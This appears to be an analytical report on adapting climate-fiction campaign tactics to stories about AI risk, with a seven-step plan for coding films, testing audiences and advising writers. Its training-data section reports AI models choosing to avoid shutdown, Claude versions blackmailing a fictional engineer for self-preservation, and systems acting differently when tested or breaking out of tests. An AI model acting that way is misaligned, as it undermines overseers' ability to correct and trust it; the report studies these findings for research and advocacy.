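Simply by including an induction hob, the kitchen scene with Ruth and Nell showed viewers something they could copy. Viewers have almost no comparable way to help prevent an AI catastrophe. They can stop using a chatbot, but that will not prevent a company from building a more dangerous system. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Placements, and the games and pledges that promote greener habits, therefore lose most of their purpose when the subject is AI. The actions left to viewers are mostly political, such as voting, joining a campaign or writing to a legislator.

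Political requests can still be as specific as those in the successful health campaigns. Channel 4's viewers, for example, wrote to their water companies about sewage. AI advocates also avoid a distraction that climate advocates face, since climate stories that dwell on shopping bags can leave viewers thinking the bags are the solution.

Public opinion gives AI advocates another reason to focus on action. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico survey in which 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. The 63% in the headline includes people who see only a moderate risk, and the poll took place while warnings from AI company employees were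 in the news, so concern may have subsided since.

The best-supported effect of climate films is that they raise concern, but going by these polls, there is less room to raise concern about AI. Fewer people seem to believe that they can make a difference. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, which gives them little reason to think that voting would help. A frightening story that ends in extinction would not change that.

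A few viewers have much more power to act than the rest. An engineer at an AI company can report a safety problem or refuse to approve a release, and a legislator can propose a law. A story about someone in such a position could influence these viewers even if it had no effect on others, but advocates can't count on them to watch.

### Seven years from founding to second count

Good Energy was founded in 2019 and published its second script count seven years later, showing only a small rise. An AI campaign that started in late 2026 and took as long would publish its second count in late 2033.

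Whether that is soon enough depends on which forecast is right. Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can, though definitions vary. In July 2026 the Metaculus community expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its best forecasters. Both medians use a demanding definition of AGI and assume that it arrives this century. The institute has reported that its median expert seems to be underestimating recent progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company's target rather than an independent forecast.

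None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe. But if the Metaculus forecast is right, the important decisions about such systems will come before the campaign's second count, whereas the institute's forecasts leave more than a decade after that count. A funder who thinks there is a 40% chance that those decisions will be over by 2033 should discount by 40% the value of a project that won't have an effect until then.

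Late climate outreach can still help, since every bit of warming that people prevent reduces the damage, but a film released after humans have lost control of AI achieves nothing. If timelines are short, series already in production, short fiction and games with frequent events are therefore better choices than contests for novels, feature films that take years to finance, or attempts to make a subject normal over decades. The argument for slow projects is that the longer forecasts may be right, in which case a campaign that produced only quick material would have little to show in 2040.

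AI also changes quickly, so a film about AI agents that goes into development now may look dated by the time it opens.

### Writers with their own dispute over AI

Few screenwriters have a personal stake in a climate plot, but many see AI as a threat to their living. In 2023 they went on strike for 148 days and won rules on how studios may use AI (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*). The contract that took effect in May 2026 keeps those rules. According to the guild's summary (WGA, 2026), studios must now also notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The WGA reports that 90.38% of voting members approved the deal. John August, whose podcast received Good Energy's playbook warmly, co-chaired the negotiating committee.

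Other groups are fighting over the same issues:

- Actors approved a contract that allows AI performers only if they add "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital avatar, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.
- More than 25 groups representing artists and creators backed a bill that would make companies disclose the copyrighted work they use for training, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office's *What They're Saying* (2026).
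- The Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 film and media professionals founded, had more than 500 signatories at its launch. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists its four concerns as consent and payment for training data, jobs, deepfakes and misuse, and human creativity.

Catastrophe is not one of the coalition's four concerns. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the coalition's founders, as saying that the threat came "from the unethical business practices" of big AI companies and not from the technology. disassociated's *Hollywood creative group seeks responsible use of AI in filmmaking* (2025) quotes the coalition as saying that "this is not a full rejection of AI".

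All this makes it easier for a consultant to get access, since writers already follow AI and distrust the companies that make it. But their dispute could also distort the stories. A writer who is angry about AI scripts may want to portray AI as a talentless imitator, which would make it hard for viewers to fear losing control of it. If a writer depicts deadly AI, viewers may also suspect that she is defending her job and find the story less persuasive.

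Labor and safety concerns about AI share a villain. A company that takes scripts without permission because its rivals do might release an unsafe system for the same reason. Audiences seem ready for stories that combine the two concerns, because Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A consultant who talked only about extinction would ignore what writers and many viewers care about most.

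Studios are harder to recruit for AI stories than for climate stories because some have a financial interest in AI. The guild needed a rule about licensing because studios may want to sell scripts to AI companies, and Amazon and Apple both commission television series and develop their own AI. An executive who approves a plot about an AI company may be criticising their own employer, which is rarely true of a plot about an oil company. A pledge like the one British broadcasters signed would be harder to get from companies with AI businesses or partners. Theatres and book publishers usually have less at stake, but they reach fewer people.

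### Party politics

AI is much less partisan than climate change in the United States. In the table, the climate figures come from Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) and NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The AI figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the Los Angeles Times, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which breaks down the Politico survey by 2024 presidential vote.

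| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should do more about climate change (March 2026) | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| Humans are the main cause of warming (March 2026) | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause (September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
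| AI is developing too fast (autumn 2026) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

On this evidence, an executive has less reason to fear that an AI story will drive away half the audience, and a mainstream series could raise the subject without seeming to take sides. Senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, headlined the same forum on AI in September 2026.

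This advantage may not last. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but 44% of Republicans now say their view of AI has improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026). Democrats have also become less confident in government regulation than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Both changes are consistent with people following their party's position, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

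Climate change shows how wide a partisan divide can grow. According to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026), the share of Democrats who worry a great deal about it averaged 49% from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 69% since, while the share of Republicans fell to 6% in 2026. AI advocates therefore have more to lose than Good Energy did from a playbook that encourages writers to favour particular politics.

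### Fiction as training data

Unlike a film about a flood, a story about a treacherous AI might conceivably make what it depicts more likely, because companies train language models on huge collections of text that include fiction. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned that a model trained to predict text about AI with bad goals may adopt those goals, and called for experiments.

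Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first controlled study, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, varying only the material about AI. They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. They repeated the test after post-training, which teaches a model to be helpful and safe.

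| Training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Web text without most material about AI | 31% | 31% |
| Web text plus 1% about misaligned AI | 51% | 27% |
| Web text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra material about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. But when the researchers added the bad examples only at the very end of the initial training, the model still made more misaligned choices after post-training (46%) than the model trained on ordinary text.

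These results concern writing about AI in general. The researchers' filter removed news and research as well as stories about evil robots, and the documents they added imitated research papers, news articles, textbooks and science fiction. Fictional stories about good AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked less well than documents that matched the test scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest that fiction devotes too much of its text to plot and scenery. That could also weaken the influence of fictional villains.

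The quantities were also enormous. One per cent of the training text was five billion tokens, or roughly 150,000 screenplays if each has about 33,000 tokens. A famous film adds more text than its script because people write reviews, summaries and fan fiction about it, but one more thriller would still be a tiny addition. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were far behind the best available, that the tests offered only two answers, and that their post-training was simpler than what leading companies use.

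Anthropic has evidence from its own, more capable models. In an earlier test, some versions of its chatbot Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI in such a situation. They did not test this by training a model without science fiction, and they attribute the failure largely to gaps in the company's safety training. They did find that stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behaviour in tests, though the stories were not about blackmail. With a large set of such stories and documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but that the company's checks can't yet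 rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

The type of character may matter more than the number of stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about people with harmless quirks. In some, a helpful character talked about bees and a dismissive one about crows. The models tended to pick up the quirks of the characters who most resembled a helpful assistant. If this applies to harmful traits too, a killer robot would influence models less than a polite assistant that secretly deceives its users, the realistic villain AI advocates want to see more often. But those stories were the models' final training, while a film script would be a small part of a much larger training set.

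The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has had to answer this charge about its own work. Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from the scenario. In *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling*, the AI Futures Project argues that post-training will account for a growing share of all training, perhaps half by 2026, so models will depend less on characters they have read about. It admits that the argument is rough.

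Developers can also address the problem. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests that they could filter out material about AI villains or label stories as good or bad during training. Either would work better than asking novelists not to write such stories, since the training data would still include decades of older ones.

The risk is therefore a weak reason to abandon warnings, but it slightly strengthens the case for including an AI character that considers doing harm and decides against it. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' study depicted an AI making that choice. However, such a character might lead viewers to think that AI will turn out fine. Advocates can write for human audiences first, because AI developers can generate training stories without showing them to the public.

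## Adapting the climate tactics to AI risk, step by step

No campaign has yet tried all seven steps below together. Findings with a named source are evidence, but the coding questions, the two-part test, the stopping points and the final ratings are inferences from the climate record and will probably need revision.

### Step 1: choose one belief or act to change

The health campaigns that changed behaviour asked for one action, so an AI campaign should be able to state its aim in one sentence. The aim might be for viewers to learn that AI systems have already broken out of company tests and into other firms' computers. This is true, and a survey can measure whether viewers know it. Or the aim might be for viewers to write to a legislator in support of independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful system. The campaign would then need to give them a bill to support and an address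 to write to. Convincing viewers that "AI could kill everyone" is a poor aim because experts disagree about it and viewers can't act on it.

The team then writes down each step from script to outcome and guesses a number for it. Suppose consultants advise 20 writers' rooms, six of them change a script, and four of those episodes are broadcast to a million viewers each. If 2% of the viewers learn the fact, and one in 400 of those 80,000 people writes a letter, legislators receive 200 letters. That many might get a meeting if they all came from one district, but would achieve little if they were spread across a whole country. Working this out first lets the team choose a different act or a narrower audience before it spends any money.

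Each guess also needs a record that could prove it wrong: the consultants' log, dated drafts, viewing figures, a survey and a count of letters.

Campaigns most often go wrong at this step by settling for "raising awareness". If nobody on the team can describe a result that would count as failure, the aim is too vague and the work should not start. If any link in the chain later produces less than a tenth of what the team guessed, the team should stop and redesign the chain.

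### Step 2: measure what AI stories already show

People have to watch the stories and code them to set a baseline, because counting the keyword "AI" would not distinguish a romance with a chatbot from a thriller about a company losing control of its system.

They first need a list to sample from. Peiro and colleagues found their 113 films by searching the Internet Movie Database for keywords about robots and artificial intelligence. The result included *The Imitation Game*, which is about wartime codebreaking. A first question should therefore remove stories in which no machine makes a decision that affects the plot. From the films and television episodes of the past five years that remain, the team draws 400 at random, with no more than one episode from any series. Stories in which the AI does no harm stay in the sample, and coders simply mark them as harmless. For the others, they answer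 four questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Example: *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system want? | To complete a task; to survive or escape; power; to hurt people; nothing, because people use it as a tool; unclear | To complete its mission |
| Why does it want that? | People instructed or trained it to; it woke up or malfunctioned; hatred or revenge; no explanation | Its makers gave it the mission |
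| Who made the decisions that led to the harm? | A company; a government; a lone inventor; a user or criminal; nobody the story shows | Officials, who hid the mission's purpose from the astronauts on duty |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Yes, and somebody tried; yes, but nobody tried; no; unclear | Yes, an astronaut disconnects it after it has killed the others |

If 40 of the 400 stories show, for example, a company making the decisions that led to the harm, the share is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. That is precise enough for a baseline but less useful for measuring change. The share in a second sample of 400 would have to reach about 14.5% for the rise to be statistically significant, and the true share would have to reach about 17% for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the rise. Coding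 1,600 stories would halve the margin of error.

Two people should code some of the stories independently. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated media, did this with 20% of its interviews and reached an agreement score of 0.80. The simple percentage of matching answers can overstate how reliable the coding is. If an answer applies to 10% of stories, two people who guessed at those rates would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common score, corrects for this. Coders who agree on 90% of stories would score (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, and would have to agree on 96% to reach 0.80. At two hours a story, coding 400 stories and having a second person code 80 of them takes 960 hours, roughly six months of full-time work for one person.

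The campaign also needs to survey its audience before it begins. Giaccardi and colleagues asked people how worried they were about global warming, how worried they thought most Americans were, and where they heard about it. Only 25% heard climate concerns from fiction. The same questions would work for AI, with one more about whether people think they can do anything about the risk.

Coders who know what the campaign hopes to find may see it in stories that don't contain it. Low agreement on the "why" question is the warning sign, because that question requires the most interpretation. If two rewrites of the rules don't bring the agreement score above 0.7, the team should drop the question. If the baseline shows that a third of AI stories already contain what the campaign wants, the campaign has little reason to ask for more.

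### Step 3: draft a two-part test and try it on films

The Climate Reality Check is easy to remember because it has two parts. In TriplePundit's *'Climate Reality Check' Challenges Representation of Climate Change in Hollywood* (2025), Joyner explains that Good Energy wanted something any writer, viewer or researcher could use, and spent about two years developing it. A first draft of an AI version could be:

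1. An AI system does serious harm, or nearly does, because of how people built, trained or used it.
2. A character who could limit or stop the system has to decide whether to do so.

The first part of the test covers misuse as well as misalignment, and excludes machines that are simply evil or that come to life by accident. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel lists machines that spontaneously develop feelings as the tenth most frequent lesson of the films and shows in his *Untold AI* series, and he treats the idea as far-fetched. The second part is included because viewers are more likely to believe that people can prevent a disaster if they see somebody with the chance to do it.

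*2001: A Space Odyssey* passes because the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew to protect the mission it was built for, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it before one of them does.

*The Terminator* fails the test. A generous coder might pass it on the first part, because a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted a computer network with its defences and that the network then decided to exterminate humanity. But it fails the second part, because nobody who could have limited the network appears in the film. The sequel does better on the second part, because the engineer whose research leads to the network learns what it will do and decides to destroy his work.

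*Ex Machina* is the hard case. Ava, a robot locked in a remote house, persuades a visiting programmer, Caleb, to help her escape. She kills her maker and leaves Caleb trapped. Her maker had designed the experiment so that she could only get out by manipulating Caleb, which satisfies the first part, and both men had chances to stop her. Yet many viewers see a prisoner escaping from an abuser, and one coder might record her motive as revenge and another as escape. Noessel notes that the AI community wonders why she would leave Caleb to die. The rules should therefore say that a story passes if people's design choices explain the harm, even if the machine also has a grievance. *Ex Machina* then passes, though viewers may still come away thinking more about men and women than about AI.

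A story can pass both tests without being good or persuasive. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* would probably pass, since its rogue AI began as an American cyberweapon, according to the Climate Reality Check website, and the hero has to decide what to do about it. But Stat Significant found the same AI a dull villain in the next instalment.

Noessel scored films instead of setting a pass mark. A film gained a point for each lesson that matched an expert recommendation and lost five for each myth, and he multiplied the total by its review rating. The surveillance drama *Person of Interest* came first and *Alien* second. A score distinguishes between films better than a pass mark, but his weights are arbitrary, and a writer could hardly apply the score to a draft.

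The most likely problem is that the test is too easy. If more than half of the 400 baseline stories pass, the team can't use it to identify what is missing and should tighten it before publishing any results. The team should abandon the test if audiences respond the same way to stories that pass and stories that fail.

### Step 4: interview writers, then build a guide

About 30 interviews would be a reasonable start, and a third of them should be with executives, because a guide cannot help writers if executives won't buy their scripts. According to TriplePundit, one writer told Joyner early on that the two things you never pitch in a writers' room were abortion and climate change. AI may not be taboo in that way, but executives could be tired of robot stories.

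Interviewers will find that writers have strong feelings about using AI as a tool. Billy Ray, a writer of *The Hunger Games*, calls generative AI "a cancer masquerading as a profit center" in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can write a scene. It can pitch a movie* (2025). Dara Resnik, whose credits include *Jane the Virgin*, admitted this year that she uses it for her own projects, and wrote that such use is pervasive but people are afraid to say so. Some colleagues applauded her and many attacked her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026). The interviews should therefore be confidential, and the campaign should take no position on whether writers may use AI. It should also pay the writers it interviews, since the number of Writers Guild members reporting earnings fell by more than 24% in two years.

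Outreach can draw on what has already made people take AI seriously. One of the writers in Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI's impact on their careers* had thought it a fringe concern until an episode by the comedian John Oliver changed their mind. That episode was about disruption to industries, which suggests introducing the subject through a topic closer to writers' own lives than extinction.

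Several parts of Good Energy's playbook carry over with little change:

- starting from a character the writer already has;
- flawed heroes, and short story premises;
- introductions to experts;
- the "no shame" advice, which can reassure writers who use AI just as it reassures those who fly.

The list of green habits has no equivalent for AI risk. New chapters would have to explain how companies train and test AI systems, who decides to release them, and which incidents have really happened, with dates. Each page should show when somebody last checked it, because a year-old description of AI may be misleading. The guide also needs a page on overused plots, with a reason for avoiding each one. In one of the fresher premises Noessel offers, a politician wins votes by vilifying all AI and ends public funding for it, which leaves secret corporate and military systems free to develop until they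 take over. This works as a story because people cause the disaster while believing they are preventing it.

The page on expert disagreement is the hardest to write. It could sort claims into three groups: what researchers have observed, what they dispute, and what a writer would be inventing. The break-ins during company tests belong in the first group, and the probability of human extinction belongs in the second, with the full range of estimates. A sceptic should write the sceptical half and approve the final version. A sample scene could then show writers how to use the disagreement. For example, Priya wants to delay a release because the system behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested. Tom answers that no test will ever satisfy her and that a less careful rival will release its own system next month. Both have good arguments, and the writer can decide who turns out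 to be right.

Guides by experts tend to become lectures. If writers praise this one but can't name a scene they used it for, it has probably become a lecture too. Six months after publication, the team should ask 50 recipients which scenes or pitches they used it for. If fewer than five can name one, the team should stop adding chapters and spend the money on consulting.

### Step 5: offer consulting under published rules

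Some of this help already exists. Plausible Studios, a collective of writers, creates stories about possible AI futures and offers consulting on them. Its members have worked in machine learning research, forecasting, policy analysis and journalism. Its public description omits who funds it and any rules it follows. Before paying for a rival, a funder could ask what the collective has worked on and what it lacks.

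Advisers may also reach writers through existing groups. The Creators Coalition on AI wants to be "a central coordinating hub" for the industry, according to PetaPixel. Catastrophe is not among its priorities, so an adviser should offer to help its members with any AI story they are working on.

Rules matter more here than they did for climate because AI companies are becoming Hollywood's investors and partners. PetaPixel reports that Disney agreed to let OpenAI's video generator use its characters as part of a $1 billion investment deal. Google put about $75 million into A24, the company that released *Ex Machina* in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times. Three sets of rules would answer most suspicions:

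- **Disclosure.** The adviser publishes its funders and its views on AI risk, tells the writer about both at the first meeting, and asks for a credit. If the studio requires secrecy, the adviser names the project after its release.
- **Funding.** The adviser takes no money from companies that develop AI or from their trade groups. No donor may see a script or choose a project.
- **Creative control.** The writer decides everything. The adviser can point out errors and suggest alternatives, and can withdraw its name from the credits but cannot block a scene. It also leaves out working instructions for weapons or hacking, which no drama needs.

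Even a willing expert will find the work difficult. John Thickstun, an AI researcher, worked with the filmmaker Sophie Barthes on a story about watermarks, hidden marks that show whether a person or a model wrote a text. He told Stanford HAI that staying faithful to the idea was hard, and that the experience gave him "a lot of empathy for screenwriters who get technology wrong". Advisers should practise on short scenes before they visit a writers' room.

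Consulting often corrects only a script's vocabulary. The technical terms become accurate, but the machine still kills people because it hates them. Applying the four coding questions to drafts from before and after the advice will show whether this has happened. If the answers to all four stay the same in each of the first ten projects, the consulting is changing only surface details and should end.

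### Step 6: choose a medium by speed, cost and reach

Existing research is little help in choosing between media. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference to how well stories persuade, but this conflicts with the analysis by Shen and colleagues. The media differ more in practical ways. The times in this table are rough estimates, except those for game events, which are based on the record of climate outreach.

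| Medium | Time to reach an audience | What the campaign pays for | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 3 to 9 months | Prizes, often under $10,000 for a dozen stories | Usually small |
| Event in an existing game | Weeks to 5 months | Design advice | Large, though few players may open the event |
| Series already in production | 6 to 18 months | Advisers' time | Often millions |
| Novel | 2 to 4 years | A grant to the author | Usually thousands |
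| New film or series | 3 to 7 years | Development, which may lead nowhere | From nothing to tens of millions |

Cost and reach mean little without the chance that the work gets made. In an invented example, a $20,000 consultation with a running series has a 25% chance of putting an idea in front of two million viewers, which gives 500,000 expected viewers at 4 cents each. Spending $500,000 to develop a film with a 5% chance of reaching ten million people also gives 500,000 expected viewers, but at $1 each. A $10,000 story contest with 20,000 readers costs 50 cents per reader. To match the series per dollar, the film would have to be 25 times as likely to change a viewer's mind. That is possible if the whole film is about AI and the series has only one scene about it, but somebody should test it.

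A small medium may also suit the intended audience better. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions before they turned to online video. If the action chosen in step 1 is one for legislators to take, a play staged near the parliament could do more than a mobile game.

Feature films easily attract funders because of their prestige. If a project has no buyer or broadcaster after 18 months, the campaign should stop paying for it and release the idea in a cheaper form, perhaps as a short story or audio drama.

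### Step 7: test the stories on audiences

The sample has to be large enough to detect a small effect. Two groups of equal size each need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, where d is the effect size. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard of significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

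A follow-up a month later is essential because the effect of climate stories tended to fade. If 30% of people drop out before then, each group needs to start with 1,570 ÷ 0.7, or about 2,240 people. At a hypothetical $15 a person, two such groups would cost about $67,000.

Braddock and Dillard found average effects several times larger than 0.1, but planning for 0.1 is reasonable because viewers at home are less attentive than participants in an experiment. If the campaign can afford to recruit only 390 people per group, it can still look for an effect of 0.2.

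Few researchers have worked on this scale. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a meta-analysis by Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), lists dozens of experiments, most with a few hundred participants or fewer. In one, 179 American students watched either an unrelated episode of the comedy *30 Rock*, an episode about climate change, or the climate episode followed by an announcement suggesting specific actions. This design is worth copying in studies of AI stories because it separates the effect of the story from that of the request. But with only about 60 people per group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or larger.

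Dropout is hard to predict. In an American study of the film *When Cancer Calls*, described in the same list, 669 of 1,006 people answered the survey 30 days later, a loss of one third. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) covers 14 studies averaging about 200 people each, and their combined total fell by only 13%, from 2,834 people at the first measurement to 2,459 at the later one. The team should also check who leaves. If frightened viewers quit more often than the control group, the people who remain will make the story look more effective than it is.

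A third group should read a factual article. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories persuade better than statistics, though stories did persuade better than other control conditions. If the article works as well as the drama, the campaign should publish articles, which cost much less.

The questionnaire should cover the belief from step 1 and check for two possible harms, which are that viewers feel more helpless and that they now think experts agree about AI. It can end with a link for writing to a legislator. Fewer people act than hold an opinion, so detecting a change in action takes a larger sample. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share who write, each group needs about 3,800 people.

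Campaigners will be tempted to measure many outcomes and report the one that improved. Registering the main outcome in advance guards against this, because readers can see whether the report leads with a different one. With 1,570 people left in each group after a month, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the measured effect. If that effect is 0.03 or less, the interval excludes effects above 0.1, and the campaign should stop promoting that story. It should stop sooner if viewers feel clearly less able to act.

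### Which climate tactics carry over

"Evidence" in the last column means that studies or records bear directly on the reason given. "Inference" means that the rating depends on judgement.

| Climate tactic | Rating for AI | Reason, or change needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing writers and executives first | Transferable | Shows whether writers or buyers are the obstacle | Inference |
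| Answering writers' factual questions | Transferable | Experts can vouch for documented incidents | Inference |
| Pitch events with studio buyers | Transferable | Record which pitches get made | Inference |
| Randomised audience tests | Transferable | Larger samples, and a follow-up after a month | Evidence |
| Story consulting | Transferable with changes | Look for scripts that already have an AI plot; refuse AI companies' money | Inference |
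| Writers' guide | Transferable with changes | Add expert disagreement and frequent updates; drop the green habits | Inference |
| Coding films by hand | Transferable with changes | Ask why the harm happens and who could stop it | Evidence |
| Two-part test | Transferable with changes | The presence of AI cannot be enough to pass | Evidence |
| Short story contests | Transferable with changes | Test different endings on readers who did not ask for AI fiction | Evidence |
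| Events in existing games | Transferable with changes | Let players decide whether to release a risky system | Inference |
| Company content pledges | Transferable with changes | Start with companies that have no AI business; set a number and a date | Inference |
| Keyword counts of scripts | Unsuited | AI is already common on screen, and words do not show causes | Evidence |
| A target for the share of scripts that mention the subject | Unsuited | Another killer robot would count as progress | Inference |
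| Passing mentions | Unsuited | A joke about robots adds nothing that viewers lack | Inference |
| Placement of everyday habits | Unsuited | Almost no household habit reduces the risk | Inference |
| Prizes for published novels | Unsuited | They are slow, and climate novels mostly reached people who were already concerned | Evidence |
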